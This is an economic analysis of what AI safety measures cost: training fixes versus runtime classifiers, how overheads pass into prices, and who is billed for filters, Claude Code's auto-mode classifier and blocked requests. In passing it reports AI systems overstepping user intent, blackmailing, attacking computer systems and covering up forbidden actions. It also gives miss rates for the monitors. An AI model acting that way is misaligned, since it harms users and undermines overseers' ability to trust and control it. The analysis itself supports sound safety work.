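$$F + qN < G + cN, \quad \text{or} \quad F - G < (c - q)N$$

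If $F$ is larger than $G$, this can happen only if $c$ is larger than $q$, and then only when

$$N > \frac{F - G}{c - q}$$

If $q$ is as large as $c$, a training fix that costs more to develop never becomes cheaper overall, however many people use the model. But a fix that needs 3 million tokens of training might cost less to develop than a good classifier, and then it is cheaper from the first query unless it noticeably damages the answers.

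Suppose a training fix costs $10 million, answering a query costs $0.002, and $G$ and $q$ are zero. The two overheads are those of Anthropic's first and current classifiers, and the other numbers are invented.

| | 23.7% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking one query | $0.000474 | $0.00002 |
| Queries needed to break even | 21 billion | 500 billion |
| Time to reach this at 100 million queries a day | 7 months | 14 years |
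| Spending on answers by then | $42 million | $1 billion |

The drop from 23.7% to 1% therefore changes which option is cheaper for many developers. A service with 100 million queries a day would recover the cost of the training fix within a year if its only alternative were the old classifier, but with the new classifier available, it would almost certainly retire the model before recovering that cost.

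When runtime checks are cheap, a training fix also can't reduce the model's ability much before the loss outweighs the saving. If an average answer is worth two cents to the person who asked, a fix that makes answers 0.1% less valuable costs $0.00002 per query, which cancels the saving from avoiding a 1% overhead. If the fix avoided a 23.7% overhead, it could make answers up to 2.4% less valuable before the saving disappeared. General benchmarks are unlikely to detect a 0.1% loss, so a developer could easily choose a fix that costs more than it saves without knowing it.

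With O'Brien's measurement, the comparison no longer needs a made-up $F$. If filtering adds 0.83% to the computing for training and a classifier adds 23.7% to the computing for answers, filtering uses less once the model has spent 3.5% as much computing on answers as it did on training. With a classifier that adds 1%, the threshold is 83%. If the 13% estimate for filtering, based on chip time, is more accurate, the thresholds are 55% and 13 times the computing for training. A popular model could pass most of these thresholds, but a model that few people use might pass none. The thresholds compare only computing, and a filter that removes some knowledge of biology does not do the same job as a classifier that blocks requests for weapons.

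### Falling prices and short lives

The price of AI is falling quickly, which makes each runtime check cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize work at the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

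If the cost of a query falls 13-fold and the overhead stays the same, the break-even point rises from 21 billion queries to 274 billion at 23.7%, and from 500 billion to 6.5 trillion at 1%. A steady fall has a more surprising effect. Suppose that a service handles $n$ queries a year for ever, and that checking costs $c$ per query today and falls 13-fold each year. All the checks it will ever run cost

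$$nc\int_0^\infty 13^{-t}\,dt = \frac{nc}{\ln 13} \approx 0.39\,nc$$

which is less than five months' worth of checks at today's price. For the service with 100 million queries a day and the old classifier, that is about $6.7 million. The $10 million training fix would have paid for itself in seven months at constant prices, but with prices falling this fast it never does.

The result will probably be less extreme. Roodman and Bye found that the fall in prices slows over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium at first, in which case some of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computing. Training fixes also get cheaper. About two thirds of the computing for O'Brien's filter was used to run existing models to produce data, and that part of $F$ should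 fall at the same rate as $c$.

Developers also spend much of the saving on better models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold. A company that always offers its best model may therefore see no fall in its cost per query. For such a company, the last row of the table is more useful than the number of queries because it does not depend on the cost per query. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If only a fifth of that quarter's spending went to answering queries, Anthropic would have reached the $1 billion threshold in about six weeks. For a company that large, a $10 million training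 fix with no side effects is cheaper than even a 1% classifier. A start-up that spends $5 million on answering queries would pay less for either classifier than for the training fix.

Short model lifetimes, by contrast, favor runtime checks over a training fix. Suppose the service with 100 million queries a day replaces its model every six months. Each model answers about 18 billion queries, and checking them with the old classifier costs $8.7 million. If the developer has to pay the full $10 million to fix every new model, the classifier is cheaper. If it can reuse 70% of the work, as with O'Brien's filter, two models cost $13 million to fix and $17.3 million to check, so the training fix is cheaper. Most of the fall in prices in Roodman and Bye's example came with a change of model, so a developer may have to pay for its training fix again just as its checks get cheaper.

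### Why developers use both

The break-even formula treats the two measures as substitutes, which is reasonable when a developer has one specific problem that either would solve. Usually each stops failures that the other misses. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a web page, and a classifier can catch that. If an attacker gets past the classifier, the filtering still limits the dangerous information they can get from the model. Someone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can run it without the classifier, but the gaps in the model's knowledge remain.

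A developer that uses both pays $F + G + (q + c)N$. Better training does little to reduce the runtime part of this bill, because the first check still has to read all the traffic. The second measure is therefore worth adding only if it prevents enough additional harm to justify its full cost, and the break-even formula has no term for harm. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks and a training fix makes half of those fail. The fix reduces the share of attacks that succeed from 5% to 2.5%. Whether that is worth $10 million depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

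Another reason to keep a runtime measure is that a developer can revise it quickly, without retraining the main model. A mistake in a pretraining filter stays until the company trains its next model from scratch. Fine-tuning is faster, but it can change the model's behaviour on any subject, so the developer has to repeat its tests. Anthropic's response to the blackmail problem took more than one round of releases. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had the narrow fix, and the broader methods came with Opus 4.5. Customers kept using Claude in the meantime, and a runtime measure can cover that period even if the training fix will eventually be cheaper.

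How long the gap lasts depends on how well alignment training carries over to new situations, and people at Anthropic have described this differently. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Kutasov's advice data changed how the model acted in scenarios very different from the training examples. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team also had a fix that failed to generalise, and it tested the successful one on a limited set of scenarios, mostly with small and medium-sized models. Lindsey was describing a team's general experience rather than a single experiment, but wrote seven months later, after Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.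 It seems likely that good alignment training can generalise widely, but that developers cannot yet predict which training will.

Lindsey concludes that developers need better monitoring of models' activations, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Such monitoring would add to runtime costs. Unreliable training also raises the cost of a training fix. If only one attempt in four produces a fix that generalises, and each attempt costs $10 million, the expected cost of a working fix is $40 million, and the break-even point against the old classifier rises from 21 billion queries to 84 billion. This assumes that the developer can tell which attempt worked, which is difficult if it has trained the model on scenarios like the ones in its test.

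## How a per-query cost reaches prices and profits

Suppose a developer charges $p$ for each query, spends $c$ on answering and checking it, and has fixed costs of $F$, which include its training fixes. If customers send $Q(p)$ queries at that price, the developer's profit is

$$(p - c)\,Q(p) - F$$

The fixed cost $F$ lowers profit by the same amount at every price, so it doesn't change which price is most profitable. A rise in the per-query cost $c$ raises that price, because the developer earns less from each query. A runtime check therefore pushes prices up directly, while a training fix affects them only if its cost leads a developer to leave the market, stay out of it or delay its next model.

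### How much of the cost reaches the price

Pass-through is the share of a rise in marginal cost that appears in the price. In a competitive market, where no seller is large enough to influence the price, it depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon_D$, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, $\varepsilon_S$, is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price they receive rises by 1%. Pass-through is then

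$$\frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon_D/\varepsilon_S}$$

Most of the cost falls on whichever side, customers or providers, responds less to price. If $\varepsilon_D$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_S$ is 2, customers pay 80% of the cost through higher prices. If the values are swapped, they pay 20%.

A monopolist behaves differently, because raising its price loses customers who were still profitable. Suppose demand is linear, so the monopolist can sell a quantity $Q$ at price $a - bQ$, and its marginal cost is a constant $c$. Its most profitable price is $(a + c)/2$, so it passes on half of any increase in $c$. The share it passes on depends on the shape of demand. If a 1% price rise always reduced sales by 2%, the monopolist would charge twice its marginal cost, and a safety check costing one cent per query would raise the price by two cents.

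*Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extended the theory from competitive markets to markets with few sellers. In both, the final split of a cost does not depend on who pays it first. In theory, customers would therefore pay the same total whether a developer added a safety fee to each bill or paid for the checks itself. A later paper with the same main title (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2021) corrected some of the article's other formulas, on added competition and on charging different groups different prices.

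### A cost for one developer or for all

A few large companies develop the most capable AI models, so neither perfect competition nor monopoly fits well. In the Cournot model, a standard account of such markets, each firm chooses how much to sell while taking the others' quantities as given, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total. Suppose $n$ firms sell the same product, demand is linear, and firm $i$ has a constant marginal cost $c_i$. Firm $i$ makes the most profit when $P - c_i = bq_i$, where $q_i$ is the quantity it sells. Adding up this equation for all the firms gives $nP - \sum c_i = bQ = a - P$, and so

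$$P = \frac{a + \sum c_i}{n + 1}$$

In a market with $n$ firms, a cost that all the firms bear raises the price by $n/(n+1)$ of the cost, while a cost that only one firm bears raises it by $1/(n+1)$ of the cost. With three firms, these shares are 75% and 25%.

Suppose three developers sell identical answers, which cost each of them $2 per million tokens to produce. Nobody would buy at $10 per million tokens, but buyers would purchase another trillion tokens for each dollar the price falls below that. A safety check then adds 40 cents per million tokens, or 20%, to the cost.

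| | Nobody checks | All three check | Only one checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $4.00 | $4.30 | $4.10 |
| Profit of a developer that checks | – | $3.61 million | $2.89 million |
| Profit of a developer that does not | $4.00 million | – | $4.41 million |

A developer that checks alone loses 28% of its profit, and its two rivals each gain 10% because some of its customers move to them. If all three check, each loses 10%. A voluntary agreement to check would be fragile, since a developer that dropped its checks while the other two kept theirs would earn $4.84 million instead of $3.61 million. The example leaves out any benefit a developer gets from checking.

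When all three developers check, customers bear about 60% of the burden, even though pass-through is 75%. Customers lose about $1.76 million, counting both the higher price and the queries they give up. The developers lose $1.17 million, because they pay a quarter of the cost and also lose some profitable sales.

More competition widens the gap between how much the price rises when every developer bears the cost and how much it rises when only one does. With ten developers, the price rises by 91% of a cost they all bear, but by only 9% of a cost that one bears alone. A rule that covers only some developers has an effect between these extremes. If it applied to two of the three, the price would rise by half the cost, and the third developer would profit from the others' compliance.

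A developer that is the only one running a check can benefit more from a cheaper check than from a rule requiring all developers to run one. In this example, if the check's overhead is 1% instead of 20%, the developer loses 1.5% of its profit, far less than it would lose if a rule required every developer to run the 20% check.

Anthropic seems to have applied similar reasoning to a much larger sacrifice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will limit the pace of its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The company is willing to bring in outside evaluators on its own, which costs much less.

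### Fixed costs and smaller developers

A fixed cost can leave prices unchanged until it is large enough to drive a developer out of the market, and then raise them substantially. Suppose each developer in the same three-firm market, without checks, must pay $1 million for a training fix. The price stays at $4, and each developer's profit falls from $4 million to $3 million. If the fix costs $5 million instead, all three lose money and one eventually leaves. The remaining two then charge $4.67 and earn $2.11 million each after paying for the fix. That 67-cent increase is more than twice the 30 cents that the 20% overhead added when all three developers checked.

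The smallest developer is the most likely to leave. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion. A $10 million training fix would cost 0.06% of that quarter's revenue, but half the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Other fixed costs of compliance, such as testing and legal advice, have the same effect if a small company has to spend nearly as much on them as a large one.

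A small company can sometimes avoid the fixed cost by building its product on a larger developer's model, which already has safety training and comes with its own checks. It then pays for safety through the price of each query, so the larger developer's fixed cost becomes part of the small company's marginal cost. But a start-up that wants to train its own model can't avoid the cost this way, and rules that impose high fixed costs may protect the companies it hopes to compete with.

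The number of AI developers that would leave the market in practice is harder to predict, because investors often fund them through years of losses. Sacra reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A new fixed cost might lead investors to demand a larger share of a start-up, or decline to fund it, long before it drove an established company out.

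### Evidence from electricity and manufacturing

Fabra and Reguant (2014), in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, studied how Spanish wholesale electricity prices changed when the European Union began requiring power companies to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Using detailed data on the companies' bids, they estimated pass-through, the share of the emissions cost that reached prices. They did this both directly, from the relationship between emissions costs and prices, and with a model of how a profit-maximising company would bid. Average pass-through was over 80%, rising to 100% at times of peak demand, according to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Pass-Through of Emissions Charges in Electricity Markets*.

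Fabra and Reguant attribute this to two features of the market. Customers barely reduce their electricity use when the wholesale price rises, and companies sell electricity through frequent auctions, which gives them little reason to absorb part of the cost.

Prices rose even though the companies had received the permits free. A company that burned more coal used up permits it could have sold, so emitting carbon still had a cost. According to UC3M, Fabra's university in Madrid, the companies made a windfall profit of 80% of the emissions costs. This is the reverse of the earlier point about fixed costs. A price can include a cost that the seller never paid if each extra unit uses up something valuable.

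Pass-through was somewhat lower in American manufacturing. Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, found that firms in several industries passed on an average of 70% of cost changes caused by energy prices to customers in the short to medium run. They also accounted for the profit that firms with market power lose when sales fall, and for firms' ability to switch to other inputs. They estimated that customers' share of the burden was 25–75% smaller than models with perfect competition and full pass-through would suggest.

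Both studies examined costs that affected many competing firms at once, so they are better evidence about a rule that requires every AI developer to run checks than about one developer that chooses to. AI customers can probably cut back more easily than electricity users, which would reduce pass-through. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have reduced their use of Anthropic's coding agent because of its running costs. Pass-through of around 70% seems a reasonable guess for an industry-wide rule, but it could easily be 50% or 90%.

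### Where AI services depart from the model

AI models are not identical, and a developer whose customers strongly prefer its model can pass on more of its own costs. If the three products were different enough to make each developer effectively a monopolist, then with linear demand a developer would pass on 50% of a cost increase, whether it alone bore the increase or all three did. The market is probably somewhere between identical products and separate monopolies. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task better.

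Developers set prices, whereas firms in the Cournot model choose quantities. If developers' products were identical and they all had plenty of spare chips, they would keep undercutting one another until prices fell to cost. A per-query cost that every developer faced would then be passed on to customers in full, but a developer could not recover any extra cost that it alone faced. The Cournot model is more realistic when computing capacity limits how much each developer can sell.

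The marginal cost of a safety check also depends on whether the provider has spare computing capacity. According to Sacra, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing purchases and leases, mostly for future years. Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Once Anthropic has committed to pay for a chip, using it for a safety check adds little to the bill, so the check is almost free if the chip would otherwise be idle. If every chip is busy, the check displaces a query that someone would have paid for, much as a company burning coal in Spain used up a permit it could have sold. Ordinary queries also cost less when a provider can process many of them together, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026).

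When chips are scarce, a rule that applies to every developer could increase their revenue. Suppose all developers are running at full capacity and must add checks with a 1% overhead. They can then answer about 1% fewer queries, and the price rises until customers want 1% fewer. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price rises by 2% and total revenue rises by about 1%. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises by only 0.5% and revenue falls. If a small developer adds the checks alone, it loses 1% of its sales and the price stays almost the same.

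The companies may not be trying to maximise profit either. According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is legally required to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with a stated public purpose. This duty could lead it to keep a safety check that reduces its profit. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

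### What the checks might cost Anthropic

Figures from Anthropic's prospectus allow a rough estimate of the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, the company had compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of that expense went on serving customers. This puts the cost of serving them at under $3 billion, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

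Neither figure separates out safety checks. Classifiers that run on customers' queries would most naturally count as part of serving customers, and training fixes as research, but Anthropic may divide them differently. If the 18 cents covers answering queries without checks, a 1% overhead adds about 0.2 cents per dollar of revenue and a 23.7% overhead adds about 4.3 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. If Anthropic passed the full added cost on to customers, that price would rise by about 4 cents at the lower overhead and 87 cents at the higher one.

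A developer is unlikely to raise a $20 price to $20.04, so it would probably absorb the 1% overhead, at least until it next revised its prices. Even then, outsiders would struggle to detect the effect because other price changes can be much larger. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra, while a 1% overhead on a third of its computing in the third quarter would cost about $33 million. Outsiders also can't tell from a price list whether a cut reflects cheaper computing or a smaller profit margin, according to PitchBook.

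In the same quarter, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, which the company attributed mainly to buying $5 billion of higher-cost computing on short contracts. It cut prices anyway, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. This suggests that a developer under competitive pressure may absorb even a large rise in costs for a while, although Anthropic might have cut prices further without that rise.

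Runtime checks could reduce a developer's profit much more through lost sales than through the computing they use. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. If serving customers took a third of its computing then, a 1% overhead for checks would have cost about $63 million. Many of these violations may not involve dangerous requests, and a customer who loses access for one kind of use may keep paying for others. But if runtime checks helped Anthropic stop even a tenth of this business, it would lose more in sales than the checks cost to run. That loss falls mainly on the developer, especially if the customers can switch to a rival that does not check.

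### Metered access, subscriptions and free tiers

Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue over the same nine months, and subscribers provided the other 21%. The theory of pass-through applies most directly to customers who pay by usage, because each query they send has a price. Some safety costs reach these customers even when the price per token does not change. For example, if a developer uses a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning so that a monitor can follow it, these customers pay for the extra tokens.

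An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects developers to start charging for each completed task instead. The developer would then bear the cost of extra tokens until it raised the price of the task. That would give it a stronger reason to make its safety measures efficient, but also to skip them.

With a flat subscription, an extra query brings in no money. The developer can respond to a higher cost per query by raising the monthly fee, accepting less profit or tightening the limits on use. Suppose a $20 plan allows each subscriber up to $8 of computing a month, and a query costs $0.002 without checks, so the limit is 4,000 queries. If the developer keeps the $8 cap, a 23.7% overhead reduces the limit to about 3,230 queries and a 1% overhead to 3,960.

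A tighter limit would take nothing from subscribers who never reach it. For those who use their whole allowance, the 23.7% overhead raises the effective price of a query by the same proportion, from 0.5 cents to 0.62 cents. Metered customers would pay only about 4.3% more under full pass-through, because computing is a small part of their price. The heaviest subscribers can therefore face a larger proportional increase than metered customers, even though the subscription still costs $20.

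Usage limits change in response to a shortage of computing. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, describes Claude subscribers reaching their limits much faster as Anthropic tried to meet a surge in demand with the computing it had. The newsletter attributes this to demand, not safety checks, but a subscriber would have no way to tell which of the two had tightened a limit.

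A developer can't cover a higher cost per query by raising the price of a free tier. It has to fund the tier from advertising, from other customers or from free users who it hopes will later pay. The higher cost therefore gives it a reason to offer fewer free queries or a cheaper model. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT, and it could pass on a cost by showing more of them.

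Even a small overhead per query can add up. If a billion people each sent 20 free queries a week, and each query cost $0.002, answering them would cost about $2.1 billion a year. Safety checks would add about $21 million a year if they raised that cost by 1%, or nearly $500 million if they raised it by 23.7%. A developer might try to save money by checking free queries less thoroughly than paid ones, but an attacker could then avoid the stricter checks by opening a free account.

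## Who is billed for safety checks today

Providers may absorb the cost of a safety check, sell the check as a separate product, or run it as an ordinary model request and charge the customer for the tokens. This choice can affect whether the check happens at all, because a customer who sees a separate charge for an optional check can save money by turning it off. In the standard theory of pass-through, prices adjust so that who is billed first doesn't affect who bears the cost in the end, but the theory assumes that the check takes place whoever pays for it.

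### Checks included in the price

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It charges for the tokens that the main model reads and writes but adds no separate fee for the classifiers, so Anthropic initially pays to run them. Customers may cover some of that cost through token prices, but they can't lower their bills by opting out of the checks.

In 2022 OpenAI introduced a free moderation service for developers that scores text for problems such as hate and violence. Developers have to connect it to their product themselves and decide what happens to flagged text, which takes engineering time. Microsoft switched on content filters by default for the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud, so the filters also cover customers who would never have set one up.

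OpenAI does not charge developers for its moderation model, but it still has to cover the cost of running it from its paid services or accept less profit. Developers who never use the model may therefore help to pay for it through the price of their tokens.

### Amazon's price list for filters

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock, and sells safety filters for them called Guardrails. According to AWS's *Model Pricing*, each filter is optional and customers pay only for the ones they use. In August 2026, filters for harmful content and for topics the customer wants to avoid each cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, where a text unit holds up to 1,000 characters. A filter for personal information cost $0.10 per 1,000 text units. Filters that look for listed words or fixed patterns, such as the format of a card number, were free. These filters take almost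 no computing, so AWS gives up little by not charging for them.

A thousand full text units hold a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens at four characters a token. One content filter therefore costs

$$\frac{\$0.15}{250{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = \$0.60 \text{ per million tokens}$$

The relative cost of filtering a prompt depends on the model. The cloud-cost firm CloudZero found that input prices on Bedrock in August 2026 ran from $0.035 per million tokens for Amazon's Nova Micro to $10 for Claude Fable 5. At $0.60 per million tokens, filtering a prompt costs 6% as much as having Fable 5 read it, but about 17 times as much as having Nova Micro read it. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so filtering costs 7.5% as much as having that model read the prompt.

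Customers also pay for answers, which cost more per token than prompts, and AWS rounds each text up to a whole number of text units. One of AWS's own examples includes both effects. A customer support chatbot receives 1,000 queries an hour, averaging 200 characters, and gives answers that average 1,500. AWS counts one text unit for each query and two for each answer. With a content filter and a topic filter, the hourly bill is

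$$1{,}000 \times 3 \times \frac{\$0.15 + \$0.15}{1{,}000} = \$0.90$$

or 0.09 cents per query. Without rounding, the 1,700 characters would count as 1.7 text units instead of 3, and the bill would be 43% lower. The table compares the 0.09 cents with the cost of the answer itself, taking a query as 50 tokens and an answer as 375. It uses Anthropic's own list price for Fable 5.2 and AWS's US prices for the other models.

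| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one answer | Cost of the two filters, relative to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 1.54 cents | 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | $1.25 / $2.50 | 0.10 cents | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | $0.62 / $1.85 | 0.072 cents | 124% |
| Gemma 3 4B | $0.04 / $0.08 | 0.0032 cents | 28 times as much |

A real chatbot would usually also send the model standing instructions and earlier messages, which would raise the cost of the answer. Even so, a company that uses a small model could easily spend more on filters than on the model, so it has the strongest financial reason to leave them off. Leaving them off may not matter much for some dangers, because a small model knows less about building weapons or breaking into computers. But a small model can insult a customer or reveal somebody's address as easily as a large one.

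AWS cut the price of content filters by 80% and of topic filters by 85% on December 1, 2024, bringing both to $0.15 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). The old prices must have been $0.75 and $1.00. At those prices, the chatbot's filters would have cost $5.25 an hour. AWS said the cut would help customers speed up their use of responsible AI, which implies it thought price was holding some of them back. This was the seller's expectation, not a measurement of how many customers added filters.

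The price was still $0.15 in August 2026, while models of a given ability had become far cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of a given ability fell to about a thirteenth each year. If a customer moves to an equally good model at a thirteenth of the price, a filter that used to cost 6% as much as the model's input now costs 78% as much. A fixed price for safety can therefore become a larger part of the bill every year.

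In June 2026, AWS began offering one part of its standard content filter separately through a new interface, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). That part checks for prompt attacks, which are attempts to override the model's instructions. Through the new interface, it costs $0.08 per 1,000 text units and the rest of the filter costs $0.07, so the two together still cost $0.15. A customer worried only about prompt attacks can pay about half. The new interface only detects problems, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, and the customer's own software has to decide whether to block anything.

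These prices don't show what AWS spends to run the filters. AWS also sells access to gpt-oss-safeguard, the OpenAI model that checks text against a written policy. The smaller version costs $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Checking a 250-token message against a 1,000-token policy, with 200 tokens of reasoning as output, would cost about 0.013 cents, compared with 0.015 cents for one content filter on the same message. The filter's price is therefore close to what a customer would pay for a substitute built on this model, though doubling the length of the policy would make the model more expensive than the filter.

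The company that runs the chatbot pays AWS, but it may pass some of the cost on to its customers. A shop, for example, may raise its prices to cover the filters, especially if its competitors buy similar ones, though it is unlikely to charge shoppers 0.09 cents per question.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. At first it asked for approval before most of these actions. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped paying close attention. They could also avoid the interruptions by switching off permission checks.

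In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder, skip the classifier. For other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, the classifier, a Claude model, reads the user's messages and the agent's actions so far, then gives a one-token verdict. If that verdict is to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

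This keeps the cost down, because most actions need only the one-token verdict and the second stage can reuse the first stage's processing of the text. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

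Customers initially paid for the classifier's tokens as part of their usage. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, of a possible "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". Individual subscribers have usage included in their fee, so the classifier used up part of their allowance. Companies on Enterprise plans pay for usage with credits, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan*, so the same tokens cost them money. Because every check includes part of the conversation, a long session with many commands could add far more to the bill than a short one.

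On August 4, Anthropic reduced the cost of the checks by reusing stored text from one decision to the next. Three days later, it stopped charging for them on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It announced this in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where it also said it would make auto mode the default. From August 14, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another mode.

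Charging for a default would have been awkward because customers would have started paying for a check they had not chosen. It would also have encouraged customers to choose the least safe alternative, bypassing permission checks, which uses no classifier tokens. A quarter of interactive sessions already started that way. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to absorb the cost. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which increases revenue on plans that charge by usage. Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes than others, although the heaviest users may have been the first to adopt it.

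The human approvals that auto mode replaced also cost money. If approving an action takes five seconds of a programmer's time at $100 an hour, each approval costs about 14 cents. A classifier that reads 20,000 tokens at $3 per million, the price CloudZero gives for Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs 6 cents, or 0.6 cents if the provider can reuse stored text at a tenth of the price. On these assumptions, auto mode saved customers money even while they were paying for its tokens, whereas most runtime measures add a cost to something that worked without them.

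Auto mode was probably also a better check than human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer would. But real users were approving 97% of requests by then, which suggests that many of them weren't reading carefully either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

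It is less clear who still pays for auto mode's checks. In August, Anthropic still charged Enterprise customers, developers who pay by the token, and customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but planned to stop within about a month. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a user's reference notes on the product, reports that a software update on September 19 ended the charge for all these groups. But Anthropic's undated documentation page *Choose a permission mode* counts the classifier's tokens as usage for the same groups.

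The documentation may describe the rules from before the update, but who pays may also depend on where the classifier runs. Anthropic can run the check on the server as part of the service, or Claude Code can send it from the customer's machine as a separate model request. According to Anthropic's documentation, the check can keep failing on Amazon's cloud until the customer's account has access to the classifier's model, which suggests that the separate request goes through the customer's account. Anthropic still let some customers choose this second method in November. Those customers probably still pay for the tokens, while most others probably stopped paying in September.

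Where Anthropic has stopped charging for the checks, it initially pays for them itself, but it could recover some of the cost through a higher monthly fee or a smaller allowance. All subscribers would then share that cost, including those who approve every action by hand, whereas the old charge applied only to people who used auto mode.

### Paying for a blocked request

Someone has to pay for any computing done on a request before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic changed its rules on this during 2026. In June, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that customers paid nothing if a classifier blocked a request before the model produced any output. By September, Anthropic had begun charging for some of these blocked requests. In November, Anthropic's guide for developers listed the following rules:

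| When the block comes | Reason for the block | What the customer pays for the blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | Cyberattacks, other breaches of the usage policy, or no named category | Nothing |
| Before any output | Biology, development of competing AI models, or extraction of the model's reasoning | The normal price of the input |
| Partway through the answer | Any | The normal price of the input and of the output so far |

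Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the three categories because, as of September 2026, its classifiers produced few false positives in them, and it may change the list as it measures more. A request that isn't billed still counts towards the customer's request limit.

The charge would be negligible for a lone attacker. Trying 1,000 versions of a 2,000-token prompt on Fable 5.2 uses 2 million input tokens, which cost $16. The charge could matter more to a company trying to copy a model by collecting its reasoning on a huge scale. If the classifier blocked 10 million prompts of that length, the company would pay $160,000 and collect no reasoning.

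The rule makes the sender pay for the computing that a blocked request uses. If Anthropic waives the charge, it initially pays instead, and may pass some of the cost on to other customers through higher prices. Charging the sender makes attackers pay, which seems fairer, but it also charges a biologist whose harmless request sets off the classifier. A provider that earns money from mistaken blocks also has less reason to prevent them. Limiting the charge to categories with few mistakes reduces both problems. In cybersecurity, where legitimate work often resembles an attack, Anthropic still initially pays for its early blocks, so it has a direct reason to make them more accurate.

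If the request falls back to another model, the customer pays that model's own price for the answer, plus any charge for the blocked attempt. When the fallback happens before any output, a biologist pays for both models to read the request, while a security engineer pays for only the fallback model to read it.

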